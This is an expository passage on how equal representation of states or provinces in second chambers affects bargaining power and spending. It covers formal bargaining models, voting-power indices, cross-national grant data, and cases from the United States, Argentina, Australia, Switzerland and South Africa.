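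Equal seats raise another problem, however a chamber's members are chosen. Mueller and colleagues point out that giving provinces of very different sizes the same representation can damage a chamber's legitimacy among the majority. In Switzerland, the media and experts have criticised the Council of States because equal seats fit the distribution of the population less and less well. The people whom special representation is meant to help also accept it only if they know that their members defend their interests. Small states may therefore value a chamber with equal seats only if it brings them visible benefits, and those benefits may turn people in large states against it.

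## When equal seats bring equal-unit members real gains

Money is the easiest benefit to measure. In many federations, overrepresented small states get more public spending per head than large ones, and political scientists long attributed this to their extra votes. Frances Lee argued that every US senator's vote is worth the same to someone building a majority, but that small states' votes take less federal money to win, because generous benefits for a small population cost little in total.

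Ansolabehere, Snyder and Ting (2003), in *Bargaining in Bicameral Legislatures*, found that extra votes alone need not bring gains. In the basic version of their model, a district in a small state can expect the same share as a district in a large one, even though the second chamber can veto any division of the money.

### Why extra votes may bring no extra money

The model divides a fixed sum among districts of equal population. Each district has one representative in the first chamber. Each state contains one or more districts and has one senator. Ansolabehere, Snyder and Ting (2002), an earlier draft under the same title, sets out the procedure, which adapts a well-known model of one-chamber bargaining by Baron and Ferejohn:

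1. Chance picks one representative, who proposes how to divide the money among the districts. Every representative has the same probability of being the proposer.
2. Both chambers vote on the proposal, and neither can amend it.
3. If a majority in each chamber accepts, the districts receive their shares and the game ends.
4. If either chamber rejects the proposal, chance picks a new proposer and the process starts again. Delay costs nothing.

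Here every member bargains separately, whereas in the navette model each chamber bargained as a single player. Representatives want as much money as possible for their own districts. They accept any offer that at least matches what they could expect from another round of bargaining, so this amount is in effect the price of their vote. Senators want money for a majority of the districts in their state. To keep the arithmetic simple, the examples below assume that senators vote for a bill exactly when most of their state's representatives do.

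Suppose a federation has 11 districts and five states. Three states have one district each, one has three and one has five. The one-district states have three-elevenths of the population but hold three of the five Senate seats. A bill needs the votes of six representatives and three senators.

A proposer from any district needs five more representatives to pass a bill in the first chamber. To win a senator, the proposer must win one district in a one-district state, two in the three-district state, or three in the five-district state. The three hardest senators to win, those of the two larger states and one small state, therefore require 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 districts. The proposer already needs that many in the first chamber, counting their own, and so never has to pay for a vote just to get the bill through the second chamber.

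This keeps the small states' prices down. If their representatives held out for more than the others, proposers would include only one small state, the minimum needed for a Senate majority. Each small state would then be in the winning coalition about a third of the time, less often than districts in the larger states. Small states could therefore expect to receive less, and their prices would fall until all 11 prices were equal.

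At that point every representative will accept a share of 1/11 in return for their vote. The proposer gives five partners 1/11 each and keeps 6/11. Each representative has a 1/11 chance of proposing and, when someone else proposes, an even chance of being a partner. The expected share is (1/11 × 6/11) + (10/11 × 1/2 × 1/11), which comes to 1/11.

Lee's argument fails in this case because a proposer does not have to offer much to win the vote of a large state's senator. The proposer has to satisfy only three of the five districts in the largest state, and the representatives of those districts also count towards the majority in the first chamber.

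The assumption about senators is a fair approximation for the United States, though senators are a little less demanding than it implies. Ansolabehere and colleagues found that, in final passage votes on spending bills from 1989 to 2000, senators supported a bill 90 per cent of the time when most of their state's representatives supported it and 64 per cent of the time when most opposed it. If senators are easier to win than the model assumes, a proposer has even less reason to pay extra for their votes.

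### Three conditions that favour small states

Ansolabehere and colleagues identified three changes that can give small states more than their share: a supermajority rule in the second chamber, proposals that start there, and projects that a state cannot divide among its districts. The table below shows the percentage of the money that a single district can expect under each change alone in the federation with 11 districts.

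| Rule | District in a one-district state | District in the three-district state | District in the five-district state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representatives propose, simple majorities | 9.1 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| Four of the five senators must agree | 14.3 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Senators propose | 15.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| States cannot divide the benefits | 16.7 | 5.6 | 6.7 |

#### Supermajorities

If a bill needs four senators, a proposer who wants a coalition of only six districts must now include all three small states. Leaving one out means winning both larger states and the other two small ones, which takes 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 districts.

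A representative whose vote every proposer needed could keep demanding more money for it. Small-state representatives cannot do this indefinitely, because a proposer can form the seven-district coalition instead, replacing one of them with two representatives from larger states. Their price therefore settles at twice that of a larger-state representative. Together, the three small states expect 43 per cent of the money with 27 per cent of the population.

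A supermajority rule in the first chamber can cancel this advantage. If a bill also needed eight of the 11 representatives, proposers would have to give benefits to extra districts anyway. They could choose those districts from the larger states, and all districts would again expect equal shares.

American senators seem to understand the value of the rule. Harry Reid of Nevada defended the filibuster, which relies on the Senate's 60-vote rule, as a protection for states with few people. Sarah Binder and Steven Smith studied 12 votes on the majority needed to end debate, and found that small-state senators were significantly more likely, in the statistical sense, to favour a stricter rule in only two of them. But Ansolabehere and colleagues pooled 69 such votes since the Second World War and found that the tendency was large and highly significant. These votes fit the prediction, though small-state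 senators may have had other motives.

#### Proposal power

The three small states make three-elevenths of the proposals when representatives propose, but three-fifths when senators propose with equal chances. Although the first chamber still has to approve the proposal, the proposer keeps whatever is left after giving the other coalition members their shares.

In the example, the senators have equal chances to propose. A senator from a one-district state keeps 65 per cent of the money for that district, while the senator from the five-district state divides the same share among three districts, the number needed to satisfy a majority at home.

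The advantage is somewhat smaller if senators can hold out for what their state might gain when their turn comes. Ansolabehere and colleagues allow for this in an example with two one-district states and one three-district state. The expected share of the money is about 27 per cent for each small-state district and about 15 per cent for each large-state district, compared with 20 per cent under equal division.

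When money bills must start in the first chamber, small states lose this advantage on the bills where it would matter most. They probably recover some of it if the second chamber can rewrite spending bills, but the model leaves out amendments, so it gives no estimate of how much.

#### Indivisible benefits

Some projects, such as a large dam or an interstate highway, benefit a whole state and cannot be limited to a bare majority of its districts. In the extreme case, each state's senator and representatives want the same thing. A proposer then has to satisfy all five districts to win the vote of the five-district state's senator.

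In the example, a winning coalition needs either the five-district state and any two others, or all four of the other states. A proposer can use the three-district state or a one-district state interchangeably in a coalition. The five-district state expects one-third of the money and each of the other four expects one-sixth, so the three-district state expects the same total as a state with a third of its population.

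Lee's argument holds under these conditions because the proposer pays more for the vote of a populous state. Small states also have this advantage when no supermajority is required and all proposals come from the first chamber. A government that mostly funds large regional projects may therefore favour small states even if its rules seem neutral.

All the figures in the table assume that members can calculate the value of every future round, which gives proposers a very strong position. In an example from *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025), three legislators take turns proposing how to divide a dollar, and if they all calculate perfectly, the first proposer gets all of it. The paper argues that the complexity of such bargaining leads to more equal divisions. If so, the right to propose is probably worth less in a real parliament than in the table,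 although it may still be the most valuable right a small state can have.

### How a second chamber can favour large states

Other models suggest that equal seats can leave small states worse off. Kalandrakis (2004) found in *Bicameral Winning Coalitions and Equilibrium Federal Legislatures* that adding seats for small states can reduce their expected share, all else equal. In bargaining models of this kind, a state that expects more also demands more for its vote, so proposers may turn to states that demand less. Greater proposal power, by contrast, raised the payoff of whichever group of states received it.

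Parameswaran (2018), in *Bargaining and Bicameralism*, identified another way large states can benefit. In a single chamber, representatives from the same state have no special reason to work together. A representative from New York City may gain more from a deal with a representative from a small state than from one with a colleague elsewhere in New York. If small states do badly in such a chamber, their representatives will accept less in return for their votes, so large-state representatives have even less reason to unite against them.

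A second chamber adds members who care about their state as a whole. A senator who proposes a bill will direct money to districts throughout the state, which wins the votes of that state's representatives. The senator then needs fewer votes from other states. Parameswaran calls this the reduced-requirement effect, and it is strongest for large states because they have more representatives.

In the federation with 11 districts, the senator of the five-district state can start with five representatives. Adding two one-district states brings the total to seven representatives and three senators, enough to pass the bill. A senator from a one-district state starts with one representative and needs five more. If every outside vote costs 1/11 of the money, the large state's senator pays 2/11 and keeps 9/11 for the state, while the small state's senator pays 5/11 and keeps 6/11.

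The reduced-requirement effect does not determine the outcome alone, because small states also benefit from their numbers in the second chamber. Parameswaran concludes that if small states are already at a disadvantage in a single chamber, adding an equal-unit chamber makes them worse off unless it greatly increases their power over the agenda. In the example, the small states' share of proposals rises from three-elevenths to three-fifths if senators make all the proposals. But if senators seldom propose, or if leaders from large states control the agenda, equal seats could harm the small states they were meant to protect.

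The models' results differ mainly because of what they assume senators want. Ansolabehere and colleagues assume that senators want benefits for a majority of their state's districts, while Parameswaran assumes that they want the largest total benefit for the state. Under the first assumption, a proposer can win a large state's senator by funding districts whose votes the proposer needs in the first chamber anyway. Under the second, the senator has a reason to organise the state's whole delegation.

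The right to propose also matters. In the basic model of Ansolabehere and colleagues, only representatives propose, so senators cannot build a coalition around their own state. Senators can do this in Parameswaran's model.

Parameswaran cites research showing that US senators pursue statewide interests that differ from those of representatives. Local interests matter too, since the distribution of defence contracts follows local economic conditions more than statewide ones. Which assumption fits better depends on the bill. A grant that a state government can spend anywhere is closer to Parameswaran's case, while a list of local projects is closer to that of Ansolabehere and colleagues.

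### What voting-power indices measure

Power indices are a simpler way to compare members of two chambers. They measure how often a member's vote would change the result, without modelling offers or payments. In *Voting Power*, Napel (2017) describes three voters with 48, 37 and 15 per cent of the votes. Any two can pass a proposal by simple majority, so all three have equal power despite their unequal votes.

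The Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices are the two best-known measures of voting power. The Banzhaf index, which Lionel Penrose devised before Banzhaf did, is the probability that a member's vote decides the result when every member votes yes or no independently and with equal probability. The Shapley–Shubik index is the probability that a member completes the majority needed to pass a bill when members join its supporters one at a time in random order.

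In the federation with 11 districts, a senator is decisive if the other four senators split evenly and the first chamber passes the bill. The probabilities are 6/16 and 1/2, so a senator's Banzhaf index is 6/16 × 1/2, or 18.8 per cent. A representative is decisive if the other ten representatives split evenly and the Senate passes the bill, so a representative's index is 252/1,024 × 1/2, or 12.3 per cent. A senator therefore has about one and a half times as much power as a representative.

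In *Power Index Rankings in Bicameral Legislatures and the US Legislative System*, Powers (2019) proved that when both chambers decide by simple majority, members of the smaller chamber usually rank higher in voting power under every index in a broad family that includes Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik. The ranking is uncertain only if the smaller chamber has an odd number of members, the larger has an even number, and the larger is less than twice the size of the smaller.

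A legislature with five senators and eight representatives meets these conditions. A bill needs three senators, or 60 per cent, and five representatives, or 62.5 per cent. The two indices put the members in opposite orders:

| Index | Each senator | Each representative |
|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf | 13.62% | 13.67% |
| Shapley–Shubik | 8.25% | 7.34% |

The reversal occurs because the two indices weight coalition sizes differently. A given representative is essential to more winning coalitions of eight or nine members than a given senator is, but the senator is essential to more of those with 10 or 11. The Banzhaf index weights every coalition equally, and the smaller ones are more numerous, so representatives rank higher. The Shapley–Shubik index gives each coalition of 11 members 12 times the weight of a coalition of eight, which is enough to rank senators higher.

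Powers also shows that, in this exceptional group, the order is sometimes the same on every index. If the larger chamber has only one more member than the smaller, representatives rank higher on every index. With 101 senators and 150 representatives, however, senators rank higher on some indices and representatives on others. In Powers's model of the US Congress, which includes the president and vice president, senators always rank above representatives.

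Machover, in *Notions of A Priori Voting Power*, argues that the indices give different results partly because some people use "power" to mean influence over whether a bill passes, while others mean the share of a prize that a member can expect from joining the winning side. Machover considers the Banzhaf index the right measure of influence. The Shapley–Shubik index is meant to measure the expected share, but Machover finds no convincing bargaining theory behind it for more than two voters.

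This distinction explains why a senator can have more power on the Banzhaf index without winning more money per district. In the example, a one-district state has a senator to itself, while the largest state's five districts share one. Small states therefore have more influence over a yes-or-no vote than their populations justify. But when the first chamber proposes how to divide money, the proposer can replace a partner who demands more money with one who demands less, so the extra influence need not raise the small state's share.

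The standard indices also leave out who writes the bill and whether members' interests are related. They treat a senator and a representative from the same state as independent voters, although money for the representative's district can win the support of both. The Banzhaf index may be a reasonable starting point for a question such as whether to ratify a treaty, but the bargaining models are more informative for dividing a budget.

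### Evidence from nine federations

Dragu and Rodden (2010), in *Representation and Regional Redistribution in Federations*, tested whether over-represented provinces receive more money. They collected data on 209 provinces, states and cantons in Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Germany, Mexico, Spain, Switzerland and the United States. The periods differ by country, but most cover more than a decade between the late 1960s and 2008.

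The outcome was each province's grants per head from the central government, divided by the national average. Dragu and Rodden compared this with the province's seats per head, also relative to the national average. For parliaments with two chambers, they averaged the two chambers' seat figures. They controlled for population, income per head, land area and whether the province contained the capital.

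The table below gives the estimated effect of seats per head, with standard errors in brackets.

| Comparison | Effect on relative grants per head | Observations |
|---|---|---|
| Annual data, no controls for provincial characteristics | 0.78 (0.03) | 3,667 |
| Annual data, with controls | 0.74 (0.04) | 3,465 |
| Annual data, with controls and earlier grants | 0.33 (0.02) | 3,264 |
| One average per province, with controls | 0.60 (0.05) | 209 |

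An estimate of 0.74 means that a province with twice the average number of seats per head would receive additional grants equal to 74 per cent of the national average, compared with an otherwise similar province with average representation. The third estimate, 0.33, looks much smaller because it holds the previous level of grants constant, and those earlier grants may also reflect extra seats. The model estimates that 53 per cent of any increase carries over each time, which implies a long-run effect of 0.33/(1 − 0.53), or about 0.70.

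According to the University of Illinois News Bureau, the published version of the study found that the most over-represented provinces could expect more than twice as much funding per person as the most under-represented, other things being equal. In some South American cases the ratio was five to one.

A study of one country might mistake the effect of poverty or a sparse population on grants for the effect of seats. Comparing federations helps because they over-represent different kinds of provinces. Argentina and Mexico tend to favour richer provinces, while Canada favours poorer ones. Germany over-represents densely populated city-states, and Australia some sparsely populated states. Dragu and Rodden found a strong relationship between seats and grants in eight of the nine countries they studied. The exception was Spain, which they considered to have the weakest regional representation.

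The relationship did not differ significantly between presidential and parliamentary systems either. This is somewhat surprising because party leaders in parliamentary systems can often prevent members from bargaining separately for their regions. Dragu and Rodden suggest that regional bargaining may instead happen inside parties, in cabinet, or between national and provincial governments.

The study still cannot show how much an equal-unit chamber contributes, because its measure combines both chambers, and in Argentina, Brazil and Mexico the first chamber also heavily over-represents some provinces. Canada's small provinces receive more money even though its Senate seldom uses its veto, so their extra seats in the Commons or their places in cabinet may matter more than their Senate seats. Some unmeasured feature of the provinces could also explain both their seats and their grants.

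The data also don't separate the effect of votes from that of proposal power. Dragu and Rodden's model has only one chamber, and a state with more seats is more likely to be the proposer. The proposer chooses a tax rate and a division of the revenue. If the proposal fails, every state keeps its original income. To win a state's support, the proposer must therefore offer it as much as its original income, which stays the same when the state gains seats.

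They illustrate this with five states that have incomes of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and share 15 votes. When the richest state's votes rise from three to five, its expected payoff rises from 3.2 to 6.27. Proposing more often accounts for 2.47 of this 3.07 gain, or about four-fifths, and being a more attractive partner accounts for the other 0.60.

Brian Knight's *Legislative Representation, Bargaining Power, and the Distribution of Federal Funds* compared projects that the US House and Senate wrote into spending bills between 1995 and 2003. Small states had a significantly larger advantage in the Senate's projects than in the House's. Both chambers had to approve the final bills, so the difference seems to come more from who drafted the projects than from who could veto the bills.

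Changes in representation provide better evidence of cause than comparisons between provinces that have always differed. Dragu and Rodden cite research showing that money in American states moved away from counties that had had too many seats for their populations after the Supreme Court's apportionment rulings of the 1960s. Transfers per head in Japan also became more equal after a 1994 reform reduced differences in representation.

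Ansolabehere and colleagues used the older American data to examine whether over-representation matters more when it occurs in both chambers than in just one. In most states, a county with 10 per cent more representation received about 1.5 per cent more in transfers. In states where both chambers were badly apportioned, it received about 2.1 per cent more. This supports the prediction that a fairly apportioned first chamber can limit, though not eliminate, the financial advantage of small units.

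Extra money for over-represented states may help poor people or rich ones. If every state in Dragu and Rodden's example has three votes, proposers choose the poorest states as partners because those states have the least income to lose. The poorest state's expected payoff rises from its income of 2 to 4.2, while the richest state's falls from 6 to 3. Giving rich states more votes can reverse this. Grants per head rise with provincial income in Argentina and Mexico, where the over-represented provinces tend to be richer, and fall with it in Canada, where they tend to be poorer.

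## Equal-unit chambers compared

Argentina, Australia, Pakistan, Russia, South Africa, Switzerland and the United States all have equal-unit chambers but little else in common. Because the units have equal seats in all seven chambers, any difference in influence must come from other features. No common measure of influence exists, so the last column of the table below gives the best available indication for each chamber.

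| Country | Seats per unit | Who chooses the members | Power over ordinary bills | Party control | Sign of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 2 per canton, 1 per half-canton | Voters, nearly always by majority rule | Absolute veto | No majority party; balance differs from the first chamber | Rejected 4 of the 10 final compromises that failed on ordinary bills, 2003–25 |
| United States | 2 | Voters, mostly by plurality | Absolute veto | Often the same party as the House | Held no final vote on 45% of House bills |
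| Argentina | 3 | Voters; two seats for the leading party, one for the runner-up | Absolute veto, but weaker control over amendments | No majority party in 2024 | Struck an income tax from a 2024 bill, but the Deputies restored it |
| Australia | 12 | Voters, by proportional representation | Veto, unless a double election and joint sitting break the deadlock | Government usually short of a majority | Governments have had a majority for only three years since 1981 |
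| South Africa | 10 delegates, with one joint vote on provincial matters | Provincial parties and premiers | First chamber can override, by two-thirds on provincial matters | One party led eight of nine provinces until 2024 | Passed a disputed health bill by eight provinces to one in 2023 |
| Pakistan | 23 per province, 4 for the capital | Provincial assemblies; the National Assembly for the capital | A joint sitting can decide | Governing coalition close to two-thirds in 2025 | Lost a dispute over election law at a joint sitting in 2021 |
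| Russia | 2, plus presidential appointees | Regional legislatures and governors | First chamber can override by two-thirds | Loyal to the president | Defied the president in 1999, but not on any major question in recent years |

### How far equal seats favour small units

Equal seats favour small units more in countries where the units' populations differ more. To measure this, Lijphart takes the tenth of the population with the most seats per head and calculates its share of the chamber's seats. Suppose the smallest state has 6 per cent of the people, the next smallest has 8 per cent, and each has ten of the chamber's 100 seats. The best-represented tenth then consists of everyone in the first state and half the people in the second, and it holds 15 seats.

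Around 2000, this tenth held 44.8 per cent of the seats in Argentina, 39.7 per cent in the United States, 38.4 per cent in Switzerland and 28.7 per cent in Australia. Canada's figure was 33.4 per cent, higher than Australia's, although Canada does not give its provinces equal seats. Australia has only six states, and Tasmania is the only very small one. The same calculation with recent census figures gives about 28 per cent for South Africa and 32 per cent for Pakistan.

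These figures are a poor guide to influence. Pakistan's Senate favours small units more than Australia's does, yet a joint sitting can overrule it on most bills. The figures also don't show whether the extra seats change any decisions. Finding that out requires looking at individual votes.

### Two votes on one American bill

Researchers can test whether equal seats decided a vote by weighting each member's recorded vote by population. Each of a state's two senators, for example, would count for half the state's people. If the result stays the same, equal seats did not decide it.

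In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a large budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on AI for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a revised version of the ban, and the House later accepted the bill without it. The Senate clearly changed the bill, but giving every state equal seats did not affect the result. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, the only senator who voted to keep the ban, would have had 1.6 per cent of the vote if votes had been weighted by state population.

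Later that day the Senate passed the whole bill by 51 to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking a 50–50 tie. Based on the 2020 census, the 50 senators who voted against the bill represented about 57 per cent of the population of the states, so it would have failed if votes had been weighted by population. Budget bills of this kind are exempt from the Senate's 60-vote rule, so a narrow majority was enough.

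Here equal seats helped a bill to pass, though their defenders usually describe them as protecting small states against laws that large states want. Equal seats can help to pass a bill or to block it, depending on which party does better in the small states.

The test does not show that a Senate elected by population would have rejected the bill. The House, whose seats are allocated by population, passed the final version by 218 votes to 214. The results differ because weighting senators' votes by population counts all of a state's people on their senators' side, including those who voted for the other party. California's two Democratic senators together count for almost 12 per cent of the country's population, although millions of Californians vote Republican.

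In 2025, both senators caucused with the same party in 47 of the 50 states. When a state's senators vote together, its whole weight goes to one side, so weighting votes by population instead of equally can change the result substantially, but if they vote against each other, their votes cancel out whatever the state's size. Equal seats can also affect spending, as Knight's comparison of House and Senate projects suggested.

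### Argentina and other Latin American chambers

Small provinces in Argentina have an even larger advantage than small American states, but the country's electoral rule usually divides each province's senators between parties. The leading party in a province gets two seats and the runner-up gets one. The senators from the province of Buenos Aires, which has 38 per cent of the country's people, can therefore vote together only if rival parties agree.

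In June 2024 Argentina's Senate split 36 to 36 on President Javier Milei's main package of economic reforms, and Vice President Victoria Villarruel broke the tie in its favour. If each senator's vote had been weighted by a third of their province's population in the 2022 census, the package would have narrowly failed, with just over 50 per cent against. But the weighting moves the balance by less than one percentage point, compared with about seven in the American budget vote.

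The main reason is that Buenos Aires split two to one against the package, so senators on both sides gained a great deal of weight. All three senators from Córdoba, another large province, voted for the package, which offset most of the opponents' remaining gain.

The Senate also removed an income tax from a companion bill on public finances. The Chamber of Deputies, where the bill had started, used its advantage over amendments to restore the tax.

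Elsewhere in Latin America, strong second chambers do not always give territorial units equal seats. Brazil gives every state three senators, and Bolivia gives every department four. Uruguay elects its senators from a single national district, so its departments have no seats of their own. Lijphart still counts its Senate among the five with powers fully equal to those of the first chamber.

Mariana Llanos and Detlef Nolte designed a detailed scale for such comparisons in 2003, which Navarro (2004), in *Intereses subestatales en legislativos bicamerales*, applied to the nine Latin American countries that then had two chambers. It scores the differences between the houses from 0 to 24:

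- The electoral system counts for up to eight points, with two each for different districts and voting rules, seats for special minorities, unelected senators and indirect election.
- A Senate no more than a third the size of the other house earns four points.
- The remaining 12 points cover the age and other qualifications senators need, the length of their terms, and whether elections to the two houses coincide or renew the Senate in stages.

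The scale records more detail than Lijphart's single point for incongruence. But it can give more points for a chamber's size than for different districts and voting rules, and it gives no separate points for equal seats per unit. A small Senate of older members with long terms could score highly even if the same parties controlled both houses in the same proportions.

The points for election timing are better justified. As Navarro explains, people who vote for both houses on the same day tend to choose the same party for each, so separate elections make different majorities more likely. A country could therefore make its second chamber more independent without changing how it distributes seats.

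Brazil also shows how a supermajority rule can matter more than equal seats. The northern, north-eastern and central-western states have 74 per cent of the seats with about 43 per cent of the population, so their senators could pass a constitutional amendment in the Senate without any votes from the south or south-east. In practice, they divide along party lines. In 2007 a proposal to extend a tax on bank transactions won 45 votes to 34 in the Senate, but this was four short of the required three-fifths, and the government lost the tax.

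### Australia's similar state delegations

Australia's Senate often makes governments negotiate, mostly because it is elected by proportional representation. All six states elect their senators by the same system, and the parties' shares do not vary much between states. After the 2022 election, the Greens had two of the 12 senators in every state, so weighting the states differently would hardly change the party's share of Senate votes.

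Labor governed alone and had 26 senators. Together with the Greens, it held 38 of the 76 seats, one short of a majority. Weighting the seats by population would have given them about 49 per cent, so they would still have needed another ally.

Giving each state equal seats did affect which allies could help the government. The Jacqui Lambie Network, a small party from Tasmania, had two senators, and either could supply the missing vote. If seats had been weighted by population, their combined share would have fallen from 2.6 per cent to 0.4 per cent. That would have been too little to close the gap, and the government would have had to negotiate with someone else.

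The Senate's most famous use of its power, the refusal to pass the budget in 1975, led to the dismissal of Gough Whitlam's government.

### Switzerland: equal chambers and equal cantons

Switzerland is the best case for studying equal seats combined with equal powers. The Council of States, the second chamber, has 46 members, and the National Council has 200. A bill can start in either council.

The two councils disagree fairly often. Vatter, Freiburghaus and Triaca report in *Deutsches Bundesrats- vs. Schweizer Senatsmodell im Lichte sich wandelnder Parteiensysteme* that about a third of the measures parliament passes go through the procedure for resolving differences. Over the long run, however, a low single-digit percentage of bills fail because the councils cannot agree.

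#### How the councils settle a dispute

Parlamentsdienste's *Faktenblatt Einigungskonferenz* (2025), a fact sheet from the Swiss parliament's staff, describes how the two councils settle differences over a bill. After the first round, they discuss only the points on which they still differ. If they have not agreed after three readings each, a conciliation conference with 13 members from each council proposes a single compromise on everything still in dispute. The council that first received the bill votes on the compromise first, then the other council votes. If either rejects it, an ordinary bill fails.

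The conference gives the Council of States half the votes, whereas a joint session would give it only 46 of 246. If its 13 members vote together, they need only one vote from the other chamber's delegation for a majority. When the bill began in their council, one of them also chairs the conference and can break a tie.

Jean-René Fournier, who presided over the Council of States in 2019, says its members use this advantage. In the preface to Mueller and Vatter's *Der Ständerat* (2020), he writes that they all attend the conference, vote as a bloc and often tip the decision towards their own council's proposal. He adds that the Council of States very often prevails when the councils resolve their differences. Fournier is an insider and gives no figures, but the equal delegations make his judgement plausible.

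The official record of failed compromises provides a firmer, if narrower, measure.

| Parliamentary term | Ordinary bills: conferences | Ordinary bills: compromises rejected | Budgets: conferences | Budgets: compromises rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–7 | 14 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2007–11 | 28 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2011–15 | 16 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 2015–19 | 20 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| 2019–23 | 25 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2023–June 2025 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
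| **Total** | **112** | **10** | **16** | **8** |

The National Council rejected the compromise on six of the ten ordinary bills that failed, and the Council of States rejected it on the other four. For example, the Council of States stopped a bill on disease prevention in 2012 and a reform of disability insurance in 2013, while the National Council stopped two revisions of the health insurance law. Neither house dominates in these cases. The figures cannot show whose wording won in the 102 compromises that passed, which would be the better measure of influence.

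Compromises on budgets fail much more often because the council that wants to spend less can get its way by rejecting them. A country needs a budget, so since 1998 the law has set each disputed item at the lower of the two councils' figures if the compromise fails. In 2023 the Council of States rejected a compromise on 132.9 million francs for extra asylum accommodation, and the government got none of the money. The National Council had used the same rule a year earlier to cut spending on vaccines.

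The 2015 Swiss elections provided an unusually good test of what happens when the houses have different majorities. Vatter and colleagues describe an absolute right-wing majority in the National Council and a potential centre-left majority in the Council of States, a sharper contrast than at any time since the federal state's founding in 1848. The councils still accepted all 20 compromises on ordinary bills in that term, but four out of five compromises on the budget failed.

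Switzerland's two chambers also nearly failed to agree on a major pension reform. The Council of States wanted to add 70 francs a month to new pensions, and the National Council opposed this through three readings. The conciliation conference kept the supplement, and in March 2017 the National Council accepted the package with 101 votes, exactly the number required. Voters rejected the reform that September, with 52.7 per cent against.

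The Council of States also won a dispute over procedure. When parliament debated a new law on its own workings in 2001 and 2002, the National Council wanted both houses to publish how each member voted. The Council of States refused twice, and the conference let each house make its own rules. The Council of States therefore kept most of its members' votes private for another decade.

#### Canton or party?

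The Council of States represents the cantons in name, but its members can ignore their cantonal governments because the constitution forbids anyone to instruct them. Vatter and colleagues find that members see themselves as representatives of their cantons, though this only slightly affects how they vote. Members defend cantonal autonomy somewhat more than the National Council does, but not very effectively.

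Swiss cantonal governments have looked for ways to influence federal policy outside the Council of States. In 1993 they set up their own conference, which now competes with the council to represent the cantons. In 2004 they made the first use of a rule that lets eight cantons force a popular vote on a law, and they won the vote. They would have had less need for either if the council had reliably defended their interests.

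Party is a better guide to how members vote. In *The Swiss Upper House*, Bütikofer and Hug (2010) compared members of the two councils using surveys and recorded votes. Members of the same party differed little in ideology between the councils. In the survey, the Council of States appeared more conservative because left-wing parties had fewer seats there, but the voting records did not consistently show this difference.

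Publishing members' votes strengthened party discipline in the Swiss Council of States. After several miscounted shows of hands, the chamber introduced electronic voting in 2014 and began to publish how members voted on the final passage of bills. Christine Benesch, Monika Bütler and Katharina Hofer studied 299 such votes, using the National Council for comparison because its rules had not changed. According to Vatter and colleagues, the three researchers found that Social Democrats became 4.9 percentage points less likely to break with their party, and members of the right-wing Swiss People's Party 11.5 points less likely.

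Members of the Council of States may still represent the people of their canton better than National Council members do. David Stadelmann, Marco Portmann and Reiner Eichenberger found that they vote with the majority of their canton's voters more often than their National Council colleagues. Most need a majority to win their seats, so they have to appeal to voters beyond their own party, and this incentive does not depend on cantons having equal seats.

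#### What population weights would change

If members vote mainly by party, the effect of equal seats depends on which parties hold the small cantons' seats. The table below is based on the members elected to the Council of States in 2015. The last column counts each member from a two-seat canton as representing half the canton's population, and the sole member from a half-canton as representing all of it.

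| Party | Votes for the National Council | Seats in the Council of States | Share of seats | Share weighted by population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss People's Party | 29.4% | 5 | 11% | 4% |
| Social Democrats | 18.8% | 12 | 26% | 40% |
| Liberals (FDP) | 16.4% | 13 | 28% | 29% |
| Christian Democrats | 11.6% | 13 | 28% | 17% |
| Others | 23.8% | 3 | 7% | 10% |

Equal seats clearly helped the Christian Democrats, who were strong in small Catholic cantons, and hurt the Social Democrats. The starkest difference between the councils was the weakness of the Swiss People's Party in the Council of States, where it had only five members despite winning the most votes in the country. Vatter and colleagues attribute this to majority voting, since many centrist voters consider the party's candidates too radical. Equal seats were not the cause, because weighting seats by population would have made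 the party weaker still.

The potential centre-left alliance of Christian Democrats, Social Democrats and Greens would also have kept its majority, with 60 per cent of the weighted vote compared with 57 per cent of the actual seats. Equal seats would not have changed the result on a question that divided the parties along these lines, such as the pension supplement.

Swiss voters also tend to divide a canton's two seats. In 2015, 18 of the 20 cantons with two seats elected either members from different parties or one party member and one independent. When a canton's two members vote on opposite sides, their votes cancel out, whether the canton is large like Zurich or small like Uri.

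The result of a closer vote can still depend on how cantons are weighted. Swissinfo's *Swiss Senate insists on counter-proposal to neutrality initiative* reported a 21–21 tie over whether to offer voters an alternative to a proposed constitutional article on neutrality. Stefan Engler, the council's president, cast the deciding vote to keep the alternative, against the wishes of the National Council and the government. Members of the Swiss People's Party and the Centre, the Christian Democrats' successor, had pushed to keep it. These parties held only two of the eight seats from the four largest cantons, where almost half the population lives. If members voted broadly by party, weighting their votes by population would have reversed the result. But the vote only kept the alternative under discussion, because the National Council also had to agree.

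The clearest Swiss case in which equal cantons decided an outcome was a referendum held outside parliament. A constitutional amendment needs a majority of voters and a majority of cantons, with half-cantons counting as half. In November 2020, 50.7 per cent of voters supported an initiative to make companies liable for human rights abuses abroad, but it failed because it won only 8.5 of the 23 cantonal votes. A canton's vote in a referendum cannot be split, so in the cantonal count, people's votes matter only in deciding which side wins their canton.

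### South Africa: one vote per province

South Africa's National Council of Provinces uses two voting methods. On bills that do not affect the provinces, its 90 delegates vote individually. If they reject such a bill, the National Assembly can pass it again by a simple majority. On bills that affect the provinces, such as health or schools bills, each delegation of ten casts a single vote as instructed by its provincial legislature. Five of the nine provinces must agree.

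If the houses disagree on a provincial bill, it can go to a mediation committee with nine members from each house. If mediation fails on a bill that began in the National Assembly, the Assembly can pass it with the votes of two-thirds of its members, or 267 of 400. The council therefore has a much stronger veto on these bills than on others.

For many years it had little reason to use that veto, because the African National Congress (ANC) controlled the National Assembly and led eight of the nine provinces. In December 2023 eight provinces voted for a national health insurance bill, and only the opposition-governed Western Cape voted against it. Weighting the votes by population would not have changed the result, because the Western Cape has only about 12 per cent of the population.

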